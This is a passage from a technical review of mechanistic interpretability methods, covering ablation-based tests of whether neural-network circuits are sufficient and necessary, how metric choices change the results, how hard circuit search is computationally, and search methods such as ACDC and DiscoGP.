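Neuroscientists have used the same pair of tests on brains for much longer. They silence a group of neurons to show that it is necessary and activate it to show that it is sufficient. Grace Lindsay argues in an essay for The Transmitter, a neuroscience publication, that these words overstate what the experiments show. Activating a brainstem structure may make a mouse cry out, but the mouse also needs lungs, vocal cords and many other brain regions in the right state. These conditions are sufficient only together, and neuroscientists almost never know the full list. A slightly different experiment can change the unknown conditions and reverse the conclusion.

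Lindsay also objects that the terms treat a behaviour as a thing with a fixed set of requirements, when it is a process that arises from many interacting parts. She would rather researchers build models that reproduce the process and the ways it can change. Other critics would keep the experiments but rename the properties "indispensable" and "inducing".

The best reply begins with Lindsay's own remark that "sufficiency is always a conditional claim". The conditions are mostly hidden in a brain, but a researcher can list them all for a neural network: which components kept running, what replaced the others, which inputs the network received and what score counted as success. Mueller defends interventions on related grounds, since researchers have full access to a network's computation and complete control over it. They can also run a stricter test than neuroscientists can, by ablating everything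 outside the circuit. Activating neurons in an otherwise intact brain resembles denoising.

This reply answers the complaint about hidden conditions better than the complaint about interacting parts. The name movers matter a great deal if the other heads stay fixed and very little if they can respond, and neither result is the true measure of their importance. But replacing the tests with a working model of the process would not help much here, because the network already is one. Researchers lack a shorter description of it, and ablation is one way to find out whether a proposed description is wrong.

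## How far does the verdict depend on the way the test is run?

Researchers can state every condition of an ablation test, but they rarely agree on which conditions to use. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven earlier circuit studies on six choices:

- how finely to divide the network
- whether to ablate whole components or single edges
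- what values to put in their place
- at which token positions
- whether to start from the clean or the corrupted prompt
- whether to overwrite the circuit or everything else

No two of the seven studies made the same six choices.

The way the test is run can change the result completely. Wang and colleagues reported that their circuit for indirect object identification kept 87 per cent of the full network's logit difference. When Miller and colleagues tested the same circuit in other reasonable ways, some scores went above 100 per cent and others fell below zero, which means that the wrong name got a higher logit than the right one. Scores were lower when the replacement values came from one other sentence instead of an average over many, and they rose steadily with the number of sentences in the average.

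Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of edges at particular token positions, but they tested it by ablating whole heads. The test that best fits their claim is to ablate edges at those positions, and this gave a median score well over 100 per cent. That is also a poor result, because a faithful circuit should match the network's performance, not exceed it.

No simple correction would make the methods agree. Taking token positions into account raised the scores of the indirect object circuit but lowered the scores of a circuit that completes Python documentation.

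### Harsh and gentle replacements

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, divide the damage from overwriting a component into deletion, which removes the information the component carried, and spoofing, which inserts false information. If an experimenter replaces a name mover's output with its output from a sentence about Alice, the later layers lose "Mary" but also receive "Alice". Only the damage from deletion shows what the component contributed.

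To keep spoofing as small as possible, they replace the component's output with the constant that does the least harm:

a* = the value of a that minimises the average of L(M_a(x), M(x)) over the task's inputs x

Here M(x) is the intact network's output, M_a(x) is its output with the component fixed at a, and L measures how far apart the two are. The search for a* uses gradient descent, starting from the component's average output. No ablation that ignores the input can give a lower average loss than a*. Any such ablation uses either one constant or a random choice among several, and the average loss over several constants can't be lower than the loss from the best one.

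Li and Janson compared optimal ablation with five other methods on indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. The table shows the loss under optimal ablation as a share of the loss under each other method. The middle column shows the results when they ablated one attention head or MLP at a time. The last column shows the results when they ablated everything outside a circuit of 1,000 edges, using the best circuit they could find for each method.

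| Replacement value | One component ablated (median) | Everything outside the circuit ablated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zero | 11% | not compared |
| Average over the task's sentences | 33% | 38% |
| Value from a random sentence of the task | 18% | 12% |
| Average over corrupted prompts | 32% | not compared |
| Value from a matched corrupted prompt | 89% | 68% |

Optimal ablation makes single components look less necessary and circuits look more sufficient, because both tests measure how well a partly ablated network performs. Harsher replacement values lower the score of the circuit alone, which makes it look less sufficient, and the score of the network without the circuit, which makes the circuit look more necessary.

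Suppose that under a gentle ablation a circuit scores 0.90 alone and the rest of the network scores 0.50, so the circuit's sufficiency is 0.90 and its necessity is 0.50. If a harsher ablation lowers both scores by 0.25, sufficiency falls to 0.65 and necessity rises to 0.75. The interaction between the circuit and the rest goes from −0.40 to +0.10, so two parts that partly duplicate each other now appear to depend on each other. Harsher ablation only tends to lower scores, because ablating components that work against the right answer can raise them.

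A researcher who tested sufficiency with a gentle ablation and necessity with a harsh one could therefore get good scores on both without having found a special circuit. The reverse combination is the hardest to pass, so a circuit that passed it would be much more convincing.

Li and Janson think optimal ablation is also a more accurate way to judge circuits. They compare it with other methods using a circuit that Wang and colleagues found by hand. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size has a loss only 29 per cent lower. Under the other methods, circuits with fewer edges have losses 84 to 85 per cent lower. If the manual circuit contains roughly the right parts, a good test should rank it near the top, and only optimal ablation does. But this argument assumes the manual circuit is right, which is part of what the test should establish.

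A circuit that passes under optimal ablation may depend on information from the trained constant. That constant can supply anything that stays the same throughout the task, such as the fact that the next word should be a name.

Whether such constant information belongs to the behaviour is partly a matter of definition. Miller and colleagues give the example of a small network, compiled from a program by Tracr, that outputs at each position the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One edge, from the input to an attention head, carries only the position of each character. Replacing its value with the value from another input changes nothing, because positions are the same in every input, so by this test the edge is irrelevant. Replacing its value with zeros destroys the position information, so by that test every sufficient circuit must include the edge.

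An earlier evaluation had penalized three search methods for missing this edge, although the ablation the methods used could not detect it. Miller and colleagues scored the methods against the edges needed under that ablation, and all three recovered the circuit perfectly.

The replacement value also sets the score of the empty circuit, F(∅). Miller and colleagues examined a circuit that recalls which of three sports a named athlete plays. Mean ablation of the whole model left accuracy at about 33 per cent, the rate expected from guessing. Using values from a corrupted prompt brought accuracy to 0 per cent, because the corrupted prompt always named a player of a different sport and the model gave that player's sport. Suppose the intact model is always right and removing a circuit leaves 33 per cent accuracy. The circuit's necessity is 1 if the empty circuit scores 33 per cent, but 0.67 if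 it scores zero.

### Edges or whole components

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports separate scores for sufficiency and necessity in five Pythia language models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. In the main task, the model reads five random words, a sixth word, ten more words and then the first five again. It should then predict the sixth word. The corrupted prompt replaces the repeated words with random ones.

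The researchers used ACDC, the greedy search method, to extract 15 circuits from each model. They varied how common the words were to see whether the models used different mechanisms for rare and common words. The average share of a model's edges in a circuit ranged from 2.8 per cent in the largest model to 30.9 per cent in the smallest.

They also tested a "shared core" for each model, made of the edges that the search selected at every level of word frequency. They ran the core in two ways. The edge-level test keeps only the selected edges. The source-level test keeps every outgoing edge of any component with at least one selected edge. The table shows the percentage of prompts that the model completed correctly.

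| Model | Intact model | Circuit alone | Circuit removed (highest result) | Core, selected edges only | Core, all outgoing edges |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70M | 49.4 | 41.7 | 0 | 29.5 | 51.3 |
| 160M | 95.9 | 92.2 | 0.4 | 61.8 | 95.4 |
| 410M | 98.8 | 96.4 | 0.4 | 51.4 | 98.9 |
| 1B | 98.7 | 93.1 | 0.4 | 41.7 | 99.1 |
| 1.4B | 97.9 | 87.9 | 0.4 | 12.4 | 97.4 |

The full circuits do well on both tests, even at edge level. In 69 of the 75 cases, removing the circuit left no correct answers, and in the other six it left one correct answer out of 225. The shared core's result depends on the unit. In the largest model, it looks almost perfect at source level but fails badly at edge level.

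The source-level score is higher because the test keeps edges that the search never selected, so it tests a larger circuit. The comparison measured only sufficiency, but a coarse unit should also raise the necessity score, since ablating whole components cuts more edges. Under a monotone test, enlarging a circuit cannot lower either score. A coarse unit can therefore inflate both, whereas a harsh ablation raises one and lowers the other. Researchers can guard against this by counting a circuit's size in the unit they ablate, because a circuit with 50 selected edges may keep thousands of edges running in a source-level test.

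But ablating coarser units can also give a lower score. Ablating whole heads gave the indirect object circuit lower scores than ablating edges, even though it left more connections intact. Some of the extra connections probably worked against the right answer. If so, the test was not monotone, because keeping more connections lowered the score.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* also shows how much the copying circuits' scores depend on the replacement value. The scores above used values from corrupted prompts, as the search had. With mean ablation, the circuits alone averaged between 14 and 68 per cent accuracy, depending on the model. With zero ablation, they averaged at most 0.5 per cent in the three largest models. The researchers think that setting so many edges to zero pushes the network into states it never reaches in normal use. Even with zero ablation, the source-level test gave accuracies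 of 35 to 90 per cent in those models. A reader could therefore call the same circuits sufficient or useless, depending on the replacement value and whether the test was source-level.

In a second task, the models had to choose between "is" and "are" after phrases such as "The curtains near the scaffold". The circuits on their own kept 89.5 to 93.8 per cent of the intact model's accuracy on average. When a circuit was removed, the rest of the model kept at most 0.89 per cent.

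This is weaker evidence of near-perfect necessity than it looks, because a model with no information about whether the subject was singular or plural would still be right about half the time. The corrupted prompt changed "curtains" to "curtain", so the ablated circuit carried evidence for "is" and pushed the model towards that answer. The result shows that the circuit outweighs the rest of the network, but not that the rest couldn't do the task if the circuit carried no information. Accuracy on the copying task is easier to interpret, because random replacement words don't favour one particular wrong answer and a guess from the whole vocabulary is almost never right.

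### One input, a dataset or every input

Suppose head H₁ produces the right name when a sentence mentions Mary first, and head H₂ produces it when the sentence mentions John first. For a single sentence that mentions Mary first, {H₁} is both sufficient and necessary. On a dataset split equally between the two kinds of sentence, {H₁} scores 0.5 for both sufficiency and necessity, and only {H₁, H₂} works for every sentence. A circuit for one input can therefore be much smaller than a circuit for the whole behaviour, and an average score may not match the circuit's score on either kind of sentence.

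Miller and colleagues found this kind of variation in the indirect object circuit, which was consistently more faithful for one order of names than for the other. Even with the test held fixed, the middle half of the individual scores covered a range of up to 50 percentage points, and a few scores reached tens of thousands of per cent. Such extreme scores can occur when the intact model gives the two names almost equal probability, because the calculation then divides by a number close to zero. A circuit can therefore match the network on average while being too strong on some sentences and too weak on others.

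The order of calculation matters for the same reason. Suppose the network's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 2.8 and 1.5. Averaging the logit differences before dividing gives 2.15 / 2.5, or 86 per cent. Calculating a percentage for each sentence gives 70 and 150, which average 110 per cent. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences first, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores by averaging the percentages.

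A dataset also can't show what happens between its examples. Hadad and colleagues therefore ask for a guarantee over a continuous region. A circuit passes if

‖f_C(z) − f_M(z)‖ ≤ δ for every input z within a distance ε of the chosen examples

where f_C and f_M are the outputs of the circuit and the full network, and δ is the tolerance. To check this, they join a copy of the circuit to the full network so that both receive the same input. They then use a verifier, a program that can prove bounds on a network's output, to show that the two outputs never differ by more than δ anywhere in the region.

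They tested this on four image datasets: CIFAR-10 (objects and animals), MNIST (handwritten digits), GTSRB (traffic signs) and TaxiNet (views from a taxiing aircraft). They ran greedy removal with zero ablation twice on each batch of images, once checking agreement only on sampled inputs and once requiring a proof at every step. Size is the average number of neurons for MNIST and of convolutional filters for the others.

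| Dataset | Size, sampled | Size, certified | Sampled circuits that held throughout the region | Time, sampled | Time, certified |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% | 0.23 s | 2,971 s |
| MNIST | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% | 0.31 s | 612 s |
| GTSRB | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% | 0.11 s | 991 s |
| TaxiNet | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% | 0.01 s | 180 s |

The certified circuits held in every case and needed at most a few extra components. The low percentages for the sampled circuits show that agreement on a sample is weak evidence of agreement on all similar inputs. Those circuits may still usually agree with the network, since a single point of disagreement in the region is enough for a circuit to fail. The certificates cover only small neighbourhoods of chosen images, and verifiers can't yet handle the largest models.

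Hadad and colleagues applied the same idea to replacement values. They required the circuit to stay within tolerance for all the values that the ablated components could take on inputs from a continuous region, instead of setting those components to zero or to an average. Of the circuits found with zero ablation, 38 to 58 per cent met this standard, as did 33 to 63 per cent of those found with mean ablation. Certified circuits of similar size all met it.

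Such a test can also be monotone by design. If a circuit works whatever values the other components take, it will still work when one of them is added, because it already works with any value that component might compute. Hadad and colleagues prove that a test requiring both kinds of guarantee is monotone under two conditions. The region for the replacement values must include the region for the inputs, and any combination of values that the components can take separately must also be possible for them together. The second condition is hard to meet, because one component's value usually limits what the others can be. When both hold, all the earlier results for monotone tests apply.

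However, a guarantee over every input can make necessity too easy to establish. If a circuit passes only when it agrees with the network on all inputs, then the rest of the network fails as soon as it gets one input wrong. A component that matters for one image in a thousand would count as necessary, although the behaviour almost always survives its removal. To show that ablation ends the behaviour throughout a region, a researcher would have to prove that the rest of the network fails on every input there, which the certificates for sufficiency don't do.

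### Where the cut-offs fall

Even when researchers agree on the ablation, the unit and the inputs, they still have to decide what counts as reproducing or ending a behaviour. Consider an invented network of 150 components in which a search has found four circuits:

| Circuit | Components | Score alone | Score of the network without it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P | 8 | 0.92 | 0.45 |
| Q | 8 | 0.60 | 0.08 |
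| R | 12 | 0.85 | 0.18 |
| S | 70 | 0.96 | 0.07 |
| Whole network | 150 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The smallest of these that is both sufficient and necessary depends on the two cut-offs:

| "Reproduces" means at least | "Ends" means at most | Smallest that passes both | Components |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.90 | 0.50 | P | 8 |
| 0.50 | 0.10 | Q | 8 |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | R | 12 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | S | 70 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | Whole network | 150 |

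None of these cut-offs is absurd, but the circuits they select range from 8 components to the entire network. The cut-offs in the first two rows select different circuits of the same size. R is probably the most informative of the four, but it fails under a strict cut-off for either property. A researcher who chose the cut-offs after seeing the scores could claim almost any result.

Search methods have their own cut-offs, such as ACDC's threshold for dropping an edge. For each model, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tried 11 thresholds, filtered the results by standards such as keeping at least 80 per cent of the intact model's accuracy, and then chose one by hand. In the largest model, the chosen threshold gave a circuit of 2,097 edges, while the thresholds on either side gave 1,197 and 3,770.

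Accuracy also has a cut-off, because it counts an answer as wrong whenever another token scores higher, even if the right token is a close second. A model can therefore retain much of its ability after ablation even if its accuracy falls to zero.

### What a paper has to report

Miller and colleagues recommend that researchers describe their procedure exactly and test a circuit in the form in which they describe it. If they call it a set of edges, they should ablate edges, and if they specify token positions, they should ablate by position. A claim that one circuit is both sufficient and necessary needs more detail, because there are two tests and each can be made easier in its own way. For readers to check such a claim, a paper has to give:

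- **All four scores:** the intact network, the fully ablated network, the circuit alone and the network without the circuit. With these, readers can apply their own cut-offs.
- **The ablation and unit used in each test.** These should be the same for both tests, and the paper should list any parts of the network that were never ablated.
- **The size of the circuit in the unit ablated**, including any edges that the test kept running but the search did not select.
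- **The inputs and the spread of scores across them**, including the worst cases, on inputs that the search did not use.
- **The cut-offs**, and whether the researchers fixed them before they saw the results.
- **Random controls for both tests.** Every copying circuit in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* outperformed 100 random sets of edges of the same size when run alone. Necessity needs a similar control, because removing a third of a small model's edges may end the behaviour whichever edges they are.
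- **Results under a second ablation**, preferably a harsher one for sufficiency and a gentler one for necessity.

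## Can a search find circuits that are both, and at what cost?

Checking whether a circuit is both sufficient and necessary takes two ablation runs per input, but finding a circuit worth checking takes much more computation. The 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small form about 2 × 10⁴³ possible circuits, so any usable search has to skip almost all of them and may miss the best one.

### How hard the problem is in general

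Adolfi and colleagues studied the problem for multilayer perceptrons, with single neurons as the components. They call a search tractable if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the network's size. Doubling the network multiplies the running time of such a search by at most a constant, but it squares the number of circuits that an exhaustive search has to try.

A problem is in the class NP if a computer can quickly check a proposed answer, however long it takes to find one. It is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in NP, and most computer scientists think no such method exists. A problem that is both in NP and NP-hard is NP-complete. Even checking an answer can be hard for problems at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, which involve deciding whether some X works against every Y. For example, confirming that a circuit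 matches the network on every possible input means ruling out a failure among exponentially many inputs.

| What the search has to find | For one given input | For every possible input |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A sufficient circuit of at most k neurons | NP-complete | as hard as anything at the second level |
| A blocking set of at most k neurons | NP-hard, no higher than the second level | NP-hard, no higher than the second level |
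| At most k neurons whose ablation changes the output | NP-complete | NP-hard, no higher than the second level |
| A quasi-minimal sufficient circuit of any size | tractable | open |

Blocking sets seem harder than plain ablation sets because a checker has to compare a proposed blocking set with every sufficient circuit in the network. Under a monotone test, a single ablation is enough to check the set, so the problem for a single input is in NP. The proof by Adolfi and colleagues shows that it is still NP-hard.

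They start from the hitting set problem, a classic NP-hard puzzle. Given a collection of sets, such as {a, b}, {b, c} and {c, d}, the task is to find at most k elements that include a member of every set. Here b and c are enough. The proof turns any such puzzle into a network:

1. Each element becomes a neuron that is always on.
2. Each set becomes a neuron that fires only if all its elements' neurons are on.
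3. The output fires if at least one set neuron fires.

A sufficient circuit must then contain at least one set neuron and all of its element neurons, so a group of element neurons is a blocking set exactly when the elements solve the puzzle. Any set neuron in a blocking set can be swapped for one of its element neurons without making the blocking set larger. A fast search for small blocking sets would therefore solve every hitting set puzzle. The argument has to exclude the input and output neurons, since ablating either one alone would end the behaviour.

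Every connection in this network is positive, so no component inhibits or cancels another, and the test is monotone. Overlapping alternatives alone make the search hard.

Adolfi and colleagues do not treat circuits that are both sufficient and necessary, but a similar argument covers them. Suppose a behaviour works if at least one pair of components on a list is intact, and the list includes all three pairs that can be formed from components x, y and z, which appear in no other pair. A necessary circuit must contain a member of every pair, so it contains at least two of x, y and z. Those two form a pair, so the circuit is also sufficient. The smallest circuit that is both is therefore the smallest set that contains a member of every pair on the list, and finding that set is NP-hard too.

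Limiting the search to small circuits can still leave it intractable. There are about 770 trillion ways to choose ten of GPT-2 small's 144 heads. Adolfi and colleagues prove that, unless a widely held conjecture is false, no algorithm for this search has a running time bounded by a fixed power of the network's size multiplied by a factor that depends only on the circuit size k. The search is no easier in general for shallow networks. Accepting an approximate answer doesn't help either, because if P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a blocking set within any constant multiple of the smallest size.

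### What this means for trained networks

These are worst-case results. Any fast search method must fail on some network, but training might never produce that network. The theorems also describe how running time grows as networks get larger, so they don't bound the search time for any one network.

NP-complete problems are often manageable in practice. For example, engineers routinely solve large cases of SAT, the NP-complete problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false values makes a logical formula true. Adolfi and colleagues point out that researchers could efficiently translate the one-input searches for sufficient circuits and ablation sets into SAT and use existing solvers. Searches for circuits that must be sufficient on every input probably can't be translated into SAT efficiently.

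Trained networks might also have a structure that makes searching easier, such as redundancy. If a network has many sufficient circuits, a search has more chances to find one. But those circuits are competing explanations, and if two of them are disjoint, neither is necessary. Redundancy can therefore make small circuits that are both sufficient and necessary rarer.

Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far counts against a generally helpful structure, because existing searches find unfaithful, oversized or inconsistent circuits. This evidence is fairly weak, since a crude method can also do badly on an easy problem.

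### Why greedy searches often work

A quasi-minimal circuit, meaning a sufficient one with at least one component whose removal breaks it, is much easier to find. Adolfi and colleagues find one by listing the components in any order and removing them from the front. The network passes the test with none removed and fails with all removed, so at some point removing one more component must turn a pass into a fail. Binary search finds such a point by repeatedly halving the range. For 144 heads this takes at most eight tests, and the search works even if the test is not monotone.

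They use this to explain the mixed record of ACDC, the greedy method from the earlier experiments. ACDC runs in polynomial time, so it is unlikely to solve the hard problems in general, but it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits. Such a circuit can look convincing because it reproduces the behaviour and has a part that visibly matters, even when many other parts do nothing.

If the test is monotone, a single greedy pass finds a minimal circuit after one test per component. This is consistent with the hardness results, which concern finding circuits below a given size. The same pass also works for both properties together. At each step, the researcher removes a component only if the circuit stays both sufficient and necessary without it. Under a monotone test, adding components to a circuit preserves both properties, so no set of components can be removed from the final circuit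 without losing sufficiency or necessity. For 144 heads, the pass takes at most 288 checks.

The greedy pass can return a circuit far larger than it needs to be. Suppose a behaviour works if head D and at least one of 100 copying heads are intact, or if at least two of heads x, y and z are intact. The circuit {D, x, y} is both sufficient and necessary. But if the greedy pass considers D first, it drops D, because x, y and z keep the circuit sufficient and D alone can't produce the behaviour. It then can't drop any copying head, because that head and D would together produce the behaviour outside the circuit. The pass ends with all 100 copying heads and two of x, y and z, for a total of 102 heads instead of three.

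### Searching through blocking sets

A greedy pass gives no indication of how far its circuit is from the smallest. Hadad and colleagues designed an algorithm that does, using the duality between sufficient circuits and blocking sets. It works as follows:

1. Ablate every single component from the full network and record each one whose loss ends the behaviour. These are the blocking sets of size one.
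2. Find the smallest set of components that includes a member of every recorded blocking set.
3. Test whether that set is sufficient. If it is, stop.
4. Otherwise, repeat with pairs, then triples, and so on, skipping any group that contains a blocking set already on the list.

In the three-head network, the first round finds only one blocking set, {D}. The smallest set that hits it is {D}, which is not sufficient. The second round skips every pair containing D and finds the blocking set {N₁, N₂}. A set that hits both blocking sets must contain D and a copying head, so the algorithm tests {D, N₁}, which is sufficient.

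If the test is monotone, this circuit must be one of the smallest sufficient circuits, since every sufficient circuit has to hit all the blocking sets on the list. If the set from step 2 fails the test in step 3, its size is still a lower bound on the size of any sufficient circuit, and this bound never falls as the list grows.

The algorithm also provides information about necessity that Hadad and colleagues do not use. It tries groups in order of size, so the first blocking set it finds is a smallest necessary circuit. A successful run therefore gives both s, the size of the smallest sufficient circuit, and b, the size of the smallest necessary one. These two numbers determine the earlier bounds on the smallest circuit that is both. In the three-head network, s = 2 and b = 1, so the bounds show that this circuit has exactly two components.

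They ran the algorithm on a network with just over 30 hidden neurons that recognises handwritten digits. Each of the 50 runs used a single image. A circuit had to meet both earlier guarantees, for nearby inputs and for replacement values, so every test was a proof with a 30-second limit. Even with blocking sets of at most three neurons, one image required thousands of proofs, which they divided among 14 parallel workers.

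No circuit was smaller than its lower bound, as the theory requires. In some runs the hitting set was sufficient, which proves that it was a smallest sufficient circuit, while in others it only gave a lower bound on the size. The binary search finished first but returned the largest circuits, and the greedy pass took longer but returned smaller ones. Ablating one of these blocking sets may not end the behaviour, because a set counts as blocking even if ablating it breaks the guarantee on only one input.

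The cost rises quickly with the strength of the guarantee:

| Search | What it guarantees | Most tests for 144 heads |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Binary search | a quasi-minimal circuit | 8 |
| One greedy pass | a minimal circuit, if the test is monotone | 144 |
| Greedy passes until nothing changes | no single component can go | 10,440 |
| Blocking sets of up to three heads | a lower bound, sometimes a smallest circuit, if the test is monotone | about 498,000 |
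| Every possible circuit | a smallest circuit | 2 × 10⁴³ |

Half a million ablations of attention heads would be feasible if each test were an ordinary run on sample sentences. The same search over the model's roughly 32,500 edges would need almost six trillion ablations. Redundancy is also a problem, because if ten heads can each take over from the others, no blocking set of three will reveal them, and the lower bound will be too low to be of much use.

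### Learning a circuit with both properties

The alternative is to give up guarantees and train a search to balance the two properties. DiscoGP, the method that Yu and colleagues introduced, learns on-off switches for a model's weights and for the edges between its components. Its objective has three terms:

L = L_faith + λ_c · L_complete + λ_s · L_sparse

- L_faith is small when the circuit alone gives a high probability to the full model's answer.
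- L_complete is small when the rest of the network spreads its probability evenly over the possible answers.
- L_sparse measures the share of weights and edges that remain switched on.

The constants λ_c and λ_s set how much weight the search gives to necessity and to small size. The second term rewards the search for leaving behind a network whose output gives no information about the correct name. If it rewarded wrong answers instead, the search could satisfy it with a network that reliably picks the wrong name.

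Yu and colleagues tested DiscoGP on GPT-2 small with zero ablation, using an agreement task, indirect object identification and factual questions such as what the capital of Canada is. They compared it with ACDC at a similar number of edges. The last two columns give percentage accuracy.

| Task | Search | Edges kept | Weights kept | Circuit alone | Circuit removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
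| Agreement | DiscoGP | 2.98% | 3.08% | 98.0 | 26.0 |
| Agreement | DiscoGP, edges only | 2.87% | 100% | 95.5 | 21.0 |
| Agreement | ACDC | 3.02% | 100% | 85.2 | 54.6 |
| Indirect object | DiscoGP | 2.03% | 1.79% | 100 | 49.2 |
| Indirect object | DiscoGP, edges only | 2.97% | 100% | 100 | 57.5 |
| Indirect object | ACDC | 2.45% | 100% | 51.6 | 50.6 |
| Facts | DiscoGP | 2.09% | 3.25% | 98.5 | 0.31 |
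| Facts | DiscoGP, edges only | 3.15% | 100% | 96.6 | 0.34 |
| Facts | ACDC | 2.55% | 100% | 0.1 | 5.00 |

DiscoGP's circuits keep nearly perfect accuracy with 2 to 3 per cent of the edges, even under zero ablation, a severe test of sufficiency.

The results for necessity are harder to interpret. On the indirect object task, removing DiscoGP's circuit reduces the model's accuracy to chance, which is 50 per cent for a choice between two names. Removing ACDC's circuit does the same, although that circuit can't do the task alone. Under zero ablation, removing a few per cent of the edges may therefore disable the model whether or not they form a working circuit. A comparison with random circuits of the same size would help to settle this. On the agreement task, which is also a choice between two words, removing DiscoGP's circuit lowers accuracy well below 50 per cent, so the rest of the model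 tends to pick the wrong word. By the standard built into L_complete, that is too low, and ACDC's 54.6 per cent is closer to the target.

Necessity matters more than usual for a method with a switch for every weight, because training has so much freedom that it might assemble a new mechanism from the model's parts instead of finding the one the model uses. Removing an artificial mechanism should leave the real one working, unless the ablation is so harsh that removing almost anything breaks the model.

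Chen, Jin and colleagues say that learned searches tend to beat heuristic ones and that DiscoGP has the best reported performance. *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* (2026) applies DiscoGP's three-part objective to speech models.

Yu and colleagues took the idea of scoring the rest of the network partly from *Discovering Knowledge-Critical Subnetworks in Pretrained Language Models* by Bayazit, Foroutan and colleagues (2023), who looked for a subnetwork whose removal erases chosen facts but spares everything else the model knows. This objective combines necessity with specificity, which rules out breaking the whole model, but it does not by itself require sufficiency. If recalling a fact takes several steps, removing one step that serves only that fact would satisfy the objective, even though that step could not recall the fact alone.

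### Choosing the size by a threshold

*Global Information Thresholding for Sufficient and Necessary Circuits*, a paper from the 2026 computer vision conference CVPR, ranks edges instead of learning switches. It then sets one cut-off for the whole network. According to PaperNotes, a website that summarises research papers, the method compares the average loss L of three networks, where loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right answer:

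- L(circuit alone) − L(full model) should be close to zero.
- L(circuit removed) − L(full model) should be large.

The method estimates how much removing each edge would change the loss, and keeps every edge whose estimate is above a threshold. A binary search adjusts the threshold to find the smallest circuit that retains a set share of the behaviour, such as 95 per cent. The method then adds some edges that fell just below the threshold and repairs any broken paths from input to output. The paper's abstract also describes a statistical test to limit the number of edges included by mistake.

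The threshold search described by PaperNotes optimises only for sufficiency, despite the title, and necessity is measured afterwards. The search is closely related to the one for quasi-minimal circuits. On GPT-2 it needed 15 evaluations for 32,491 edges, as many as a binary search would need.

PaperNotes gives both scores at three sizes for indirect object identification. The factors below convert the added loss into the typical drop in the correct name's probability, assuming the loss uses natural logarithms.

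| Edges | Added loss, circuit alone | Probability divided by | Added loss, circuit removed | Probability divided by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 75 | 2.72 | 15 | 5.84 | 340 |
| 750 | 0.76 | 2.1 | 8.43 | 4,600 |
| 1,500 | 1.14 | 3.1 | 8.07 | 3,200 |

Sufficiency and necessity improve and worsen together in these figures, although PaperNotes presents the figures as a compromise between the two. Going from 75 to 750 edges improves both scores, and going on to 1,500 worsens both. The first step gives up small size to improve both properties. The second shows that the scores are not monotone in circuit size, so some of the added edges must interfere. A binary search can therefore miss a smaller circuit that meets the target, because it rules out every size below one that fails.

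The 750-edge circuit supposedly retains about 95 per cent of the behaviour, yet it typically gives the right name less than half the probability that the full model does. The 95 per cent must therefore refer to some other measure. The necessity score uses a loss that, unlike the logit difference, also rises when general damage makes every name less likely, so a large increase does not show that the model can no longer choose between the names.

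Compared with the strongest rival ranking method, thresholding mainly improved sufficiency. It reduced the loss added by running the circuit alone from 1.01 to 0.76, but raised the loss after removal only from 8.33 to 8.43. PaperNotes also reports tests on GPT-2, Qwen-2.5, Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1 using the benchmark *MIB* (2025). One of the benchmark's main scores, CPR, is the area under a curve of faithfulness against circuit size. Thresholding scored 2.01 for GPT-2 on the indirect object task, between rivals at 1.85 and 2.30, and had the highest score, 3.72, for Gemma-2. But CPR does not measure what happens when the circuit is removed, and a circuit can score higher by outperforming the model.

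### One point or the whole curve

None of these methods shows how much necessity a circuit of a given size must lose to become more sufficient. Yu and colleagues varied the size of DiscoGP's circuits and found nearly perfect accuracy on the indirect object task down to about 1 per cent of the edges, but they plotted accuracy only for the circuit on its own. They report both properties for just one circuit per task and type of switch. The threshold method gives both scores at three sizes, but all three circuits come from the same ranking, so they don't show what another circuit of equal size could achieve. The combined noising and denoising objective covers more sizes, but it too uses a single balance between the two properties.

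A researcher could try to trace the curve by training DiscoGP repeatedly with different values of λ_c while holding the size fixed. However, adding up weighted scores can miss the most balanced circuits. Suppose three circuits of equal size have these scores:

| Circuit | Sufficiency | Necessity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| C | 0.40 | 1.00 |

Any weighted average of B's scores is 0.65. A and C both average 0.70 with equal weights, and one of them averages more with unequal weights, so the search never returns B. To find B, the researcher would have to set a minimum for one property, such as a sufficiency of 0.60, and maximise the other. Repeating this with different minimums would trace the whole curve, but would require a new search for every point and every circuit size.

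## Which circuits found so far pass both tests?

The smallest sufficient circuit may also be necessary, or it may pass both tests only after a researcher adds components to make it necessary. A study can also find two different sets of components, one sufficient and one necessary, and present them as a single result.

### Six early circuits under formal tests

By 2024 researchers had published circuits for several tasks, but they had tested them in different ways. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) applied the same statistical tests to six of them. The six included two circuits from small transformers compiled by Tracr, one that outputs the proportion of "x" and one that reverses a short sequence, and two from GPT-2 small, for indirect object identification and the greater-than task.

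The last two came from small transformers without MLPs. In the induction task, the model repeats a continuation from earlier in the text, such as "ley" after "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs". In the docstring task, it predicts the next variable name in the documentation of a Python function.

Shi and colleagues used three strict tests:

- **Equivalence:** the circuit and the full model should each do better than the other on about half the inputs. A circuit fails if its share of wins is significantly outside the range from 40 to 60 per cent.
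- **Independence:** with the circuit removed, the score of the rest of the model on each input should have no statistical relationship to the full model's score.
- **Minimality:** removing any one edge should matter more than removing a useless edge. To get useless edges for comparison, they added random paths to the circuit and removed edges from those.

| Circuit | Edges | Inputs on which it beats the model | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
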